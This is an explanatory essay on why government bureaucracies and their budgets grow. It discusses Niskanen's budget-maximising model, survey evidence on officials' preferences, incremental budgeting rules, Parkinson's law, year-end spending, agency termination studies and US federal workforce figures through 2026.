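Law & Liberty's *The Problem of Bureaucracy* accepts that growth does little for officials' salaries but suggests that they gain when they leave. The more intrusive a regulation is, the more a business will pay a former official to help it cope. If this is right, officials have a reason to want more complicated rules, which they can write without a bigger budget. Their agency would gain power over other people's affairs, but a researcher who looked only at its spending would miss it.

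*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects appraisals of Niskanen's theory and evidence on it. According to Johnson and Libecap, the evidence Blais and Dion summarised gave the budget-maximising hypothesis only limited support, partly because officials' interests have little to do with the size of their budgets.

### What do senior officials say they want?

Officials can want a larger budget even if it won't make them richer, so what they say they want is also relevant. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (Dolan, 2002) compared the spending preferences of the American public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers in the federal government. Dolan asked about 15 programmes in 1996 and 1997 (Government Executive, 2002), and the executives wanted more spending than the public on only two, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security,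 the state pension programme, 47 per cent of the public wanted an increase, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the executives.

Dolan also looked at whether officials favoured their own departments. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public on health care, child care and AIDS research, which their department handled. They thought that state schools, which the department did not run, deserved more money. Officials trying to maximise their department's budget would have favoured its own programmes.

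One difficulty, which Dolan acknowledges, is that the public may not know how much the government already spends. A commenter on *Refuting the "iron law of bureaucracy"?* (CronoDAS, 2010), a forum post about her findings, gives the example of foreign aid. Many Americans want it cut, but when asked what share of the budget it should get, they name a figure above the actual one. Suppose aid takes 1 per cent of the budget. A voter who thinks it takes 20 per cent and wants 10 would answer "less", while an official who knows the true figure and wants 2 per cent would answer "more", even though the official wants far less aid than the voter. This may be why foreign aid was one of the two exceptions.

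Another commenter notes that officials could want smaller increases than the public and still want increases. This wasn't the case for spending on Social Security, which very few executives wanted to increase. But most of the executives presumably worked outside Social Security, so their answers are weak evidence of what they wanted for their own offices. An official may think the country spends enough on health and still want ten more people in her division. She may also answer guardedly, because a senior civil servant who asks for more money for her own department sounds greedy.

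Dolan's results are strong evidence against the view that officials want the largest total budget, but they don't show that officials are selfless. Dunleavy's self-interested official could have given the same answers, since she cares little about money that her department pays out to other people. The officials' wish for less spending is therefore compatible with his bureau-shaping theory, but gives it little support. Testing this theory properly would mean asking officials separately about their own staff and running costs, comparing the types of agency that Dunleavy distinguishes, and checking whether senior officials try to shed routine work.

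The salary figures also fit Dunleavy's theory only loosely. He expects junior staff to gain more than senior staff when an agency grows, and the estimated effect was smaller for senior staff. But the gap between 4.4 and 3.3 per cent is small, and both estimates are too uncertain to show that the two groups differ.

### Agency heads who want no growth

Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, used eight surveys from 1964 to 1998 that put the question more directly to the heads of US state agencies. In any one year, agency heads varied widely in how much they wanted to expand, and a substantial proportion wanted no expansion of either their own agency's programmes and spending or the state's overall budget.

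Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, analysed about 9,500 responses from eight surveys between 1974 and 2008. They too found a notable number of agency heads who wanted neither their agency nor the state budget to grow. The two studies share an author and cover many of the same years, so the second adds little independent confirmation, but it looks more closely at why some officials don't want growth. Arapis and Bowling found that this depended on the officials' own characteristics and attitudes, the governor, the groups the agency served, and the state's budget rules and finances. Some of these influences persisted for decades, while others mattered only in certain years.

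These surveys avoid the main weakness of Dolan's because the heads were answering about their own agencies. But when tax revenue is falling, a head who answers "no expansion" may only mean that she doesn't expect to get any. If she changes her answer as soon as the state has money again, the budget rules have limited what she expects more than what she wants. The finding that state finances affect these preferences is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

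Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, also studied state agency heads and found that those who wanted to serve a broad public interest or to be open about their budgets tended to want less growth. This conflicts with Niskanen's view that an official who wants to improve things for the public would also seek a bigger budget. But people who describe themselves as public-spirited may also be more careful not to sound greedy, which could explain some of the pattern.

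Voting records offer a partial check on what people say. If government employees expect to earn more when government grows, they should be especially keen to vote. Johnson and Libecap compared them with private-sector employees of similar age, education, earnings and occupation in two American elections:

| Employer | Extra chance of voting, 1984 | Extra chance of voting, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 1.6 points | −1.1 points |
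| State government | 4.0 points | 9.1 points |
| Local government | 6.2 points | 9.1 points |

The differences in turnout were not statistically significant for federal employees. They were for state and local employees, but Johnson and Libecap think this was because more of those employees owed their jobs to politicians and could lose them after an election. The figures also cover only turnout, not whether people voted for a bigger government. Blais, Dion and a colleague found that American public employees were somewhat more likely to support the Democrats, whom they took to be the party of expansion, but the link was modest at best.

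In a survey of Michigan voters, state employees wanted the state to spend less, as did the electorate as a whole. But state and local employees wanted local spending to rise slightly, while private-sector voters wanted it cut. Some public employees therefore seem to prefer a slightly larger government than other people do.

### Wanting money for a purpose

Whether officials want a larger budget can depend on what they would have to do with it. Johnson and Libecap describe how this changed in the United States Forest Service. In the 1960s, most of its professional staff had trained in managing and harvesting timber, and both selling more timber and getting a larger budget suited their idea of what the service was for. The environmental movement then changed the sort of people the service hired. The Department of Agriculture, to which the service belongs, had 4,945 foresters and 121 wildlife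 biologists in 1972. By 1991 it had 5,399 foresters and 1,159 wildlife biologists, most of them presumably still in the Forest Service.

John Mumma was the first wildlife biologist to become a regional forester. The Bush administration wanted more timber from the 15 national forests he was responsible for, and he openly resisted, although more harvesting would have helped the Forest Service's budget. His superiors asked him to resign. Mumma resembles one of Downs's zealots, who care about a particular policy, and his case suggests that zealots don't always try to maximise their budgets. He might have fought for more money if it had been for protecting wildlife.

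Other officials' preferences also seem to come partly from outside their jobs. *Influencing policy at the top of the federal bureaucracy*, a doctoral dissertation based on a sample of 500 men and 500 women in the Senior Executive Service, found that the men and women differed in their spending priorities much as men and women in the general public did. We would not expect this if officials simply wanted whatever enlarged their agencies.

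### Why budget requests are hard to read

Officials' budget requests, like their survey answers, are an unreliable guide to how much they want, because officials negotiate over their budgets. Suppose the head of the bridge bureau wants £18 million and expects the legislature to cut whatever she proposes by a tenth, so she asks for £20 million. Another head, who wants £20 million and expects to get it, asks for the same amount. The requests alone don't show which of them wants the larger budget. Arapis and Bowling similarly warn that officials may ask for more or less than they would like.

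Surveys may also reach the wrong people. The senior executives in the dissertation influenced budgets within their own organisations, but they had much less contact with Congress and the White House budget office than with colleagues in other agencies. Many of them had probably never asked a legislature for money. Their political superiors would have decided the final request, and might have increased or cut what the executives proposed.

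Governments often assume that agencies will ask for too much. Chile's budget law limits how many people an agency may employ and how much it may spend on them. *Controlando al "burócrata maximizador del presupuesto"* (Cornejo Rallo, 2021) argues that controls like these presuppose an official who maximises her budget, and that Niskanen's idea is therefore still relevant. But a government might impose such limits even if most officials would not overspend, so the limits show what Chile's budget office is worried about, not how many officials would overspend without them.

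Cornejo Rallo also explains how payrolls can rise within the Chilean limits. The head of an agency can move staff on temporary contracts to a higher grade. She may do so because the staff associations press her, because good people are leaving for better-paid posts, or because she thinks the staff deserve it. Often the money comes from posts that are temporarily empty. Suppose an agency has 100 people on £30,000 each, and ten of them leave during the year. If each post stays empty for three months, the agency saves £75,000, enough to give everyone a rise of £750. The rise costs another £75,000 the following year, whether or not anyone leaves, so the agency eventually needs a larger budget, even if its head never wanted a larger agency.

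American supervisors have raised pay in a similar way. The average grade of federal white-collar staff rose from 8.16 in 1980 to 8.39 in 1984, and to 8.69 by 1989. Johnson and Libecap estimate that regrading added 3 per cent to the typical employee's pay between 1980 and 1985, beyond what Congress had authorised. That is about as much as senior staff could expect to gain if their agency doubled in size. A supervisor who wants to reward her staff can therefore regrade their jobs instead of campaigning for a larger budget.

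### Do legislatures pay as much as Niskanen predicts?

The claim that bureaus get the largest possible budget is easier to test than the others, because it makes predictions about spending. In 1981 the economist Thomas McGuire worked out how a bureau's output should respond to its costs if Niskanen was right.

The reasoning is simplest if every inspection costs the same amount $c$. When cost is the tighter limit on the bridge bureau, it carries out

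$$Q = \frac{2(a-c)}{b}$$

inspections. The percentage rise in output for each 1 per cent fall in cost is then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{a-c} .$$

Cost is the tighter limit only when $c$ is more than half of $a$, so this figure is always above 1. Economists call such demand elastic. With $a = 200$ and $b = 1$, as before, suppose the cost of an inspection falls by a tenth, from £120,000 to £108,000. The bureau then carries out 184 inspections instead of 160, and its budget rises from £19.2 million to £19.9 million. If an inspection already costs less than £100,000, the bureau is at the other limit, and it carries out 200 inspections for £20 million even if the cost falls further. In both cases, a fall in cost does not reduce the bureau's budget.

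A legislature that decides for itself might well keep some of the saving. If the cost of an inspection falls from £60,000 to £54,000, it buys 146 inspections instead of 140 and spends £7.9 million instead of £8.4 million. McGuire found that existing research on public spending supported neither Niskanen's prediction nor a related one about how many people bureaus employ.

This is a serious problem for Niskanen's model, but it doesn't show which part is wrong. Officials may not want the largest budget, or they may want it but fail to persuade the legislature. VoegelinView makes a similar point about politicians. Lewin had argued that politicians don't try to maximise votes, because they don't reliably stimulate the economy before elections. But if voters punish pre-election stimulus, a politician who cared only about votes would avoid it too. A failed prediction counts against a motive only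 if the motive would have led to the predicted behaviour. Bureaus also seldom sell their output, so researchers have to estimate what an inspection or an hour of policing costs, and errors in those estimates could hide a real effect.

Other researchers have tried to work out how much of the growth of government the public wanted. Kiewiet (1991), in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites a 1977 study by the economist Thomas Borcherding, who used income, wealth and population to explain that growth. Borcherding concluded that rising public demand accounted for only about half of it. Officials may have contributed to the other half, but the estimate can't show how much, because that half includes everything else his measure of demand left out, such as pressure from contractors and pensioners. It would also include rising wages. For example, if inspectors' wages rise by 2 per cent a year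 more than prices and each inspector does no more work than before, the same inspections cost 49 per cent more after 20 years.

Comparing the costs of public agencies and private firms doesn't settle the question either. In Niskanen's original model, the bureau carries out too many inspections but does them efficiently, so a budget maximiser could be running a bureau whose costs match a private firm's. If the firm does the same inspections for less, this suggests waste, but the official may want a large discretionary budget or may dislike hard work. A test of her motive would have to establish whether the last few inspections were worth doing.

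The evidence supports a much weaker hypothesis than Niskanen's. Some officials want larger budgets, especially for work they believe in, but many don't, and American federal officials can expect almost no extra salary from a larger agency. Officials' budget requests are not a reliable guide to what they want, and the evidence on public spending gives little reason to think that legislatures pay the most they would be willing to. An agency can still grow when its head has no desire to enlarge it, as when a Chilean agency regrades its staff a few at a time for reasons that seem fair to everyone involved.

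## How do standard procedures make budgets and staffs grow?

When the head of the bridge bureau prepares next year's budget, she probably starts from this year's figure rather than from the number of bridges the country needs to inspect. She adds something to that figure, and the legislature argues mostly about the addition. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described budgeting this way in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). Political scientists call it incrementalism, because each decision is a small adjustment to the one before.

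Incremental budgeting rests on two shared expectations. The base is the part of the budget that everyone expects to continue, usually about as much as last year's grant. Fair share is the expectation that agencies will divide any increase or cut roughly equally. A bureau with a base of £10 million that asks for £11 million therefore has to defend only the extra £1 million. If £2 million of the base pays for work that stopped being useful years ago, that money may stay in the budget because nobody reviews it.

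Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, reject incrementalism as a general theory but give its supporters' reasons for it. Small changes are easy to reverse if they turn out badly. Officials who can't foresee much like to know roughly what to expect from each other. American institutions also overlap and conflict, which pushes everyone towards compromise, and last year's figure is a compromise they have already accepted.

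### Two rules and a growth rate

In 1966 Wildavsky, Otto Davis and Michael Dempster turned this description into equations in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*. Let $x_t$ be what an agency requests for year $t$ and $y_t$ what Congress grants. In the simplest version, the agency asks for a fixed multiple of last year's grant, and Congress grants a fixed share of the request:

$$x_t = \beta\, y_{t-1} + \xi_t , \qquad y_t = \alpha\, x_t + \eta_t .$$

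The terms $\xi_t$ and $\eta_t$ stand for whatever is special about that year, such as a flood or a scandal. Without them, the two rules together give

$$y_t = \alpha\beta\, y_{t-1} .$$

Suppose the bridge bureau has a budget of £10 million and asks for 10 per cent more each year, and the committee always grants 95 per cent of the request. The bureau requests £11 million and gets £10.45 million. Its budget grows by 4.5 per cent a year and doubles in about 16 years, although neither side has a rule about how large the bureau should become.

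The budget grows only if $\alpha\beta$ is more than 1. If the committee grants 90 per cent instead of 95, the budget falls by 1 per cent a year, even though the head still asks for 10 per cent more every time. If wages and prices rise by 4.5 per cent a year, the doubled budget pays for no more inspections than before.

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky tried several such rules on the 1947 to 1963 budgets of 56 American agencies outside defence. For most agencies, one of the simple rules fitted the figures very closely. They also found points where an agency or Congress seemed to switch to a new multiple. Many of these were in the first budgets of the Eisenhower administration, which ended twenty years of Democratic presidents.

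The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because requests and grants both tend to rise over time. Suppose the bridge bureau's requests rise steadily from £10 million to £20 million over 11 years, while the committee grants the full request one year and 90 per cent of it the next. Requests and grants still have a correlation of 0.97, but the budget alternates between falls of up to 5 per cent and rises of 17 to 21 per cent, so 4.5 per cent growth would not describe any single year well.

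Thompson, Hand and Dothan nevertheless defend theories of this kind, which they say have been remarkably successful at explaining what governments spend on particular programmes and departments. They find the standard economic model imprecise for this purpose.

### Is the rule a habit or an old bargain?

The equations describe the figures but don't show what anyone was thinking. The head of the bridge bureau may ask for 10 per cent more out of habit, or because she expects the committee to cut 5 per cent.

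Suppose she is frank and asks for only 4.5 per cent more. If the committee still takes off 5 per cent, she gets £9.93 million, less than she had last year. Similarly, if the committee stops cutting while she keeps padding, the budget grows by 10 per cent a year. Neither can safely drop its rule alone, so the two rules could last for decades, even among people who think carefully about what they are doing.

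The breaks in these rules during the Eisenhower years suggest that people revise them when political conditions change, as careful bargainers would. But a new administration also brings in new people, who may have had different habits. In the traditional account, agencies pressed for more money and congressional committees held spending down. Malachowski, Bookheimer and Lowery (1987), in *The Theory of the Budgetary Process*, cite research suggesting that these roles later changed considerably. If a committee stops holding spending down, requests that made sense as a response to its cuts could make budgets grow rapidly.

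The rule probably began as a bargain and later became a habit. Somebody found out what the committee would accept, and an official who joins the bureau ten years later learns that 10 per cent is the normal amount to ask for. She benefits from the bargaining without having to repeat it. This is close to the truce that Nelson and Winter described, and she may not know what the rule adds up to over 16 years.

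### Two assistants for every official

A budget rule produces growth only while the legislature keeps paying. Parkinson (1955), in a satirical essay for *The Economist*, looked for the source of growth within the office. He began by remarking that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion", and concluded that the size of a staff need have little to do with how much work it has.

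His example is a civil servant called A who feels overworked, rightly or wrongly. A could resign, but he would lose his pension. He could share the work with a colleague, B, but B would then compete with him for the next promotion. So he asks for two subordinates, C and D. He wants two because C alone would take on half of A's work and become almost his equal. When C complains of overwork in turn, he gets two assistants. D must get two as well to keep the peace, so seven people now do the work A used to do alone.

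When a letter arrives, it passes among the seven officials, each of whom drafts, amends or comments on the reply. Official A finally deletes the others' additions, corrects the grammar and sends what he would have written by himself, then goes home late. One official working alone would have nobody to consult, but seven form 21 pairs, any of which may need to agree on something. This extra work is real, so an inspector who checked whether everyone was busy would find that they were.

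A is planning his own promotion, not an office of seven. The office grows because the custom is to answer a complaint of overwork with two more juniors, and that could continue under a successor who cared much less than A about his rank.

Parkinson's main evidence came from the Admiralty, which ran the British navy. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. Over the same period, according to Time's *Books*, the navy's capital ships fell from 62 to 20 and its officers and men from 146,000 to 100,000. The number of officials grew at a compound rate of about 4.2 per cent a year, close to the growth rate of the bridge bureau's budget. Parkinson gives 5.6 per cent because he divides the total percentage rise by 14.

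Parkinson foresaw the objection that a modern navy with submarines and aircraft needs more experts. He replied that the dockyard staff, who included the technicians, had grown by only 40 per cent, half as fast as the officials in London. That is a fair reply, but he never measured the officials' work, so he couldn't show that it hadn't grown. Closing bases and paying pensions to discharged sailors also takes clerks. His other example, the Colonial Office, kept hiring while the empire shrank, but a colony that is about to govern itself may need more attention from London for a few years. He also chose both departments himself, and he had reason to leave out any department whose staff had shrunk along with its work.

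The essay ends with a formula, plainly a joke, for the number of new staff needed each year. It adds the years between an official's appointment and retirement to a number of man-hours, then divides by the number of units the department administers, so halving the navy would double the hiring. Parkinson says the answer always lies between 5.17 and 6.56 per cent, however much work there is.

### When does such an office keep growing?

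More than fifty years later, three researchers in Vienna replaced the joke with a working model. Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, follow a staff in which everyone enters at the bottom. Each year an average share $p$ of the junior staff win promotion, and each promotion brings $r$ new juniors into the office. A share $\gamma$ of the staff resign, and those who stay long enough retire. If $N$ is the number of juniors and $q$ is the share of them who reach retirement that year, the number next year is

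$$N_{t+1} = \big(1 - \gamma + (r-1)p\big)(1-q)\,N_t .$$

The term $(r-1)p$ expresses Parkinson's idea, since each promotion takes one person out of the junior ranks and adds $r$ people to them. The whole staff then grows or shrinks at the same steady rate as the juniors.

For careers of 40 years, their equations give these results:

| Juniors promoted each year | New juniors per promotion | Staff resigning each year | Yearly change in staff |
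|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1% | +3.8% |
| 5% | 1 | 1% | −1.9% |
| 2% | 2 | 1% | −0.4% |
| 5% | 2 | 5% | −0.2% |

An office that follows Parkinson's custom of two juniors for every promotion grows by 3.8 per cent a year in the first case but slowly shrinks in the last two. With 1 per cent resigning, it grows only if it promotes more than about 2.2 per cent of its juniors a year. In the model, administrators multiply only if promotions are frequent enough and people seldom leave, whereas Parkinson said they were "more or less bound to multiply".

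Klimek and colleagues show that the mechanism is coherent, and that a government could control it by changing how it promotes people. They don't test it on the Admiralty's personnel records, although they note that promotion rates and numbers of subordinates are measurable. The model also has no legislature that could refuse to pay for new juniors, so it describes pressure for growth better than actual growth.

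### Why agencies spend everything by the last day

Many governments take back whatever an agency hasn't spent when the financial year ends. *Use It or Lose It* (Khalil, Kim and Lawarree, 2019) gives examples of the spending this leads to in the last few weeks of the year. The American Department of Veterans Affairs spent $311,000 on television sets that stayed in storage. A Senate subcommittee chairman found cartridges for an obsolete printer stacked to the ceiling, left over from a predecessor's year-end purchases. Canadians call this period "March Madness" because their financial year ends in March.

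The rule has a stronger effect when the legislature also treats last year's spending as the base. Suppose the bridge bureau has £500,000 of its £10 million budget unspent near the end of the year. If it spends the money on new furniture, its base stays at £10 million, and next year it gets £10.45 million. If it returns the money and the committee takes £9.5 million as the new base, it gets £9.93 million. Assuming the usual growth continues, returning £500,000 once costs the bureau about £6.4 million over the next ten years. The year-end rush to spend keeps the budget from shrinking after a year when the work cost less than expected, but it doesn't itself make the budget grow.

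In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending*, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) used federal purchasing records to examine the size of the year-end spending rush and what the money buys. In a later version of the study, cited by Khalil and colleagues, spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. That week would then account for almost 9 per cent of the year's purchases, compared with about 2 per cent if spending were even. Projects bought at the end of the year were also 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the middle of the quality scale.

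Some of the year-end rush is reasonable, because careful officials hold money back for emergencies, such as a bridge collapse, and spend what is left in the final month. Haste may not fully explain the low scores, since officials may also leave their least promising projects until last.

One federal agency could carry unspent money for computer projects into the following year. Liebman and Mahoney found that its spending on these projects showed neither a year-end surge nor a drop in quality. The agency may be unusual in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the surge elsewhere is not just a habit. Officials apparently respond to an inherited rule against keeping unspent money, which makes a last-minute purchase sensible even for those who might prefer to save. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that letting agencies keep unspent money could raise the benefit from this spending by up to 13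 per cent, though this figure comes from a model fitted to the data, not from a trial.

### Can a wasteful rule still be the best one?

A legislature might have good reasons to keep the rule. Requiring all spending to fit within one year lets the legislature regularly check what agencies have committed themselves to. Khalil and colleagues add that an official who can't save money for later may work harder now.

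In their model, an official receives a fixed budget and tries to bring costs down, for instance by finding a cheaper contractor. The harder she works, the higher the probability $q$ that costs will be low. Her effort costs her $q^2/2\psi$, where a larger $\psi$ means that the work comes more easily to her. Let $\Delta$ be how much better off she considers herself when costs are low. If she must use the money this year or lose it, she has one chance, and she does best by choosing

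$$q = \psi\Delta .$$

If she can roll the money over, she waits when costs are high and tries once more next year, with the same probability of success. In the basic version of the model, this leads her to choose

$$q = \frac{2\psi\Delta}{1+2\psi\Delta} .$$

If $\psi\Delta$ is 0.5, she chooses a 50 per cent chance of low costs under either policy. A second try raises her overall chance to 75 per cent, so the legislature should let her roll the money over. If $\psi\Delta$ is 0.95, she works hard enough for a 95 per cent chance when she has only one try. With two tries, she relaxes to 66 per cent each time, which gives 88 per cent overall, so the legislature does better with the wasteful-looking rule that gives her one try. That rule becomes the better choice when $\psi\Delta$ reaches about 0.87.

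Khalil and colleagues show that use-it-or-lose-it is best when the official cares strongly about the bureau's work or when the budget is large. An official devoted to safe bridges dislikes having to spend leftover money on furniture and works to avoid it, while one who likes furniture doesn't mind. The argument is purely theoretical and depends on effort making a large difference to costs. It implies that stockpiles of unused supplies are not enough to prove that legislatures have chosen badly, though it doesn't show that actual legislatures have chosen well.

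Niskanen's idea of paying officials to save money can also go wrong. Until recently, Alabama law let sheriffs keep whatever they didn't spend on prisoners' meals. Two sheriffs bought a truckload of cheap sausages and served corn dogs at every meal for about three months. Another used leftover food money to buy a $740,000 beach house. A 2017 bill in Congress proposed a much milder version, with bonuses for federal employees who identify unused funds.

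### Most budgets barely change, and a few change enormously

A constant growth rule has a serious empirical problem, because budgets don't grow constantly. Jones and Baumgartner write the rule with a steady growth rate $k$ and a random part $v_t$, so that the proportional change in a programme's budget $P$ is

$$\frac{P_t - P_{t-1}}{P_{t-1}} = k + v_t .$$

If many small, separate causes make up the random part, the changes should follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the average. Jones and Baumgartner compared this prediction with inflation-adjusted budget changes in American federal programmes from 1947 to 2003. The typical programme grew by about 4 per cent a year, much as a simple rule would suggest. But there were far too many tiny changes for a bell curve, too few medium-sized ones and too many huge ones.

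Baumgartner (2012) says that most of the changes lay between a cut of 5 per cent and a rise of 15 per cent. There were so many very large rises that he had to group everything above 150 per cent together to keep his graph readable. For comparison, Jones and Baumgartner drew a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If such a curve were centred on 4 per cent, only about a quarter of changes would fall between −5 and +15 per cent, and fewer than one in a million would exceed 150 per cent.

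Some budgets can change sharply even when the typical change is small. Breunig (2006) reports that the median change in Danish budgets from 1985 to 1986 was a rise of 1.4 per cent, but energy and environment lost more than 20 per cent that year, while foreign affairs and justice gained 13 per cent. Researchers have found similar distributions in British and German national budgets, American cities and Texas school districts.

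Baumgartner and Jones call the pattern punctuated equilibrium, meaning long periods of stability with occasional bursts of rapid change. They attribute it to how policymakers pay attention. Policymakers ignore most signs of trouble until something makes one vivid, as photographs of prisoners did for the abuse at Abu Ghraib, and then react strongly. If they weighed every sign each year, they would make many moderate adjustments instead. For example, if the need for bridge inspections rises by 3 per cent a year but a committee acts only when the shortfall exceeds 20 per cent, it changes nothing for six years and then raises the budget by 23 per cent in the seventh, so average growth is still 3 per cent a year.

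Institutions can add to the delay, because a budget needs more people's agreement than a speech or a hearing does. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that institutional friction increases as a proposal moves towards a final decision in the United States, Belgium and Denmark.

Jones and Baumgartner go further and claim that any distribution other than a bell curve rules out incrementalism as the sole explanation. That is too strong because it assumes all budgets are equally variable. Suppose budget changes usually differ from the average by about 3 percentage points for nine programmes in ten, and by about 40 for the tenth. Even if each programme's changes follow a bell curve, a graph of them all will have a tall peak and long tails. Variability can also change over time. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* summarises research that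 found this in public opinion surveys, one of the things governments respond to. Workman and Thomas (2024) report a continuing dispute about measurement, in which some scholars treat small adjustments and large jumps as two separate features of budgets instead of opposite ends of one scale.

Even so, an agency's habit of asking for 10 per cent more can't explain a rise of 150 per cent. We also need to know how much of the growth comes from small yearly increases and how much from jumps. Segal and Baumgartner found that almost 65 per cent of budget changes belonged to series lasting four years or more, so budgets often do move gradually in one direction. But 21 per cent of the growing series produced 80 per cent of the increase. If every agency had followed the same rule, the growth would have been spread much more evenly.

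Some long periods of budget growth may come from formulas, which need even less thought than a yearly request. If a law promises £10,000 a year to everyone over 65, a 2 per cent rise in the number of pensioners raises the pension budget by 2 per cent, without anyone at the pension agency asking for it.

Jumps and standard procedures can also work together, because a jump raises the base. If a bridge collapses and the legislature doubles the bureau's budget to £20 million, next year's argument is about whether to add £2 million, not whether the emergency is over. Parkinson's own figures for the Colonial Office fit this pattern better than they fit his law. He calculated only peacetime growth, leaving out the war years. But his percentages, combined with the staff totals that Klimek and colleagues give (372 in 1935 and 1,661 in 1954), imply that the office had about 450 people in 1939 and 1,140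 in 1947. More than half of the growth from 1935 to 1954 therefore came in the eight years he left out, and after 1947 the office kept adding staff from the higher level.

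## What stops organisations from expanding without limit?

Neither of the departments in Parkinson's essay still exists. The Admiralty became part of the Ministry of Defence in 1964, and the Colonial Office merged with another department in 1966. But Britain kept its navy, and much of the departments' work continued under new names. Whether this counts as the death of two agencies depends partly on the definition, and researchers who count deaths differently have reached almost opposite conclusions about how long government agencies last.

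### Do government agencies ever die?

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, looked for 175 organisations that had existed inside American executive departments in 1923, and found that only 27 of them (about 15 per cent) had gone by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, listed 426 federal agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by 1997. He gives the share as 62 per cent, but his counts come to 59 per cent, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

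Much of the difference comes from which agencies were sampled. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 did not exist in either of Kaufman's two years, so he never counted it. Suppose a government sets up ten agencies every year, of which six close after ten years and four last forever. After 50 years it has 260 agencies, 200 of them permanent. Someone who checks those 260 agencies 50 years later finds that 60 have closed, or 23 per cent. Someone who lists the 500 agencies created during the second 50 years finds that 240 have closed, or 48 per cent. Both counts are correct, but the first leaves out most of the short-lived agencies.

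Lewis also points out that Kaufman studied only agencies in executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. His own list starts in 1946, so it can't show directly whether older agencies were equally fragile.

His definition of an ending is also fairly broad. He counts an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. The Council on Economic Policy lasted only a year before another board absorbed it. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, lost its staff and most of its functions. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) similarly distinguish between ending an agency and ending its policy.

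Lewis's figures are therefore good evidence that a particular agency can lose its money and authority, but poor evidence that government as a whole gives them up. He agrees that government rarely abandons an activity, and after 1946 more agencies were created than closed. Still, agencies don't seem unusually safe compared with other organisations. Glor (2013) compared death rates across studies of many kinds of organisation, and expected private firms to have the highest, but found the highest average in the American federal government. Such comparisons are rough, because one study may count a merger as a death and another may not.

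### Who closes them?

An agency's risk of closure depends heavily on who is in power and on how the agency was created. Lewis estimates that the risk rises by about 67 per cent when the president belongs to a different party from the one that held the presidency when the agency began. The risk is about twice as high when one party controls both Congress and the presidency as when control is divided. Agencies that Congress created by law are about half as likely to close as those created by presidential order.

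Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that agencies were less likely to close when deficits were high, which suggests that closures are not mainly a way of saving money. They also found that the risk of closure peaked about five years after an agency began. An agency that has survived its early years and has supporters in one branch of government may therefore be fairly safe, whether or not its work is worth the cost.

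Organised supporters also seem to help agencies survive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. Three closed, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The article attributes its survival to a lively network of groups around it, though four cases can't rule out other explanations.

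Size appears to protect agencies much less than people suppose. Lewis used a separate line in the federal budget as a sign of an agency's size and found no clear effect on survival in his main analysis. *Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) cites research in which budget size had very little effect on survival, and suggests that what people believe about an agency's size may matter more. If so, the head of the bridge bureau would protect it better by winning allies among road builders than by hiring another 50 inspectors.

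### Eighty years of federal staff

An agency can also survive and shrink. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the American civil service, gives yearly staff figures in OPM's *Executive Branch Civilian Employment Since 1940*. They leave out the Postal Service:

| End of financial year | Department of Defense | Other agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 256,000 | 443,000 | 699,000 |
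| 1945 | 2,635,000 | 736,000 | 3,370,000 |
| 1950 | 753,000 | 686,000 | 1,439,000 |
| 1969 | 1,342,000 | 960,000 | 2,301,000 |
| 2000 | 651,000 | 1,127,000 | 1,778,000 |
| 2014 | 723,000 | 1,356,000 | 2,079,000 |

In the five years after the Second World War, the American government cut its civilian staff by 57 per cent, almost entirely in defence. Civilian staffing fell by another 23 per cent between 1969 and 2000. Staff outside defence almost doubled between 1950 and 2014, but so did the country's population. The Department of Agriculture employed 98,000 people in 1940 and 94,000 in 2014, while the number working for veterans' services rose from 40,000 to 340,000 after several wars increased the number of veterans.

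At the lowest rate in Parkinson's joke formula, 5.17 per cent a year, the 699,000 employees of 1940 would have become about 29 million by 2014. The actual growth rate was about 1.5 per cent, even when measured from a low point before the war. The figures fit a government that hires when it has a war or a new programme to staff and often lets people go afterwards.

But they include only direct employees. If Congress limits an agency's staff and the agency hires contractors to do the same work, the table will wrongly suggest that the limit restrained the agency.

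### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration set out to shrink the whole federal workforce. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, covers 22 large agencies. Their combined staff fell by 11.3 per cent, from 2,268,585 at the end of 2024 to 2,012,614 in January 2026. Every agency shrank, by amounts ranging from 0.9 per cent at the Department of Homeland Security to 45.6 per cent at the Department of Education. The Agency for International Development gave the auditors no data, but Office of Personnel Management figures show that it went from 4,895 employees to 258.

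About 378,000 employees left during the year, and the agencies hired 127,000. Of those who left, 83 per cent resigned or retired, many after accepting an offer of several months' paid leave, and only 2 per cent were formally laid off. The Social Security Administration, with more than 50,000 staff, hired 91 people all year. So a government can shrink its agencies quickly by paying people to leave and not replacing them.

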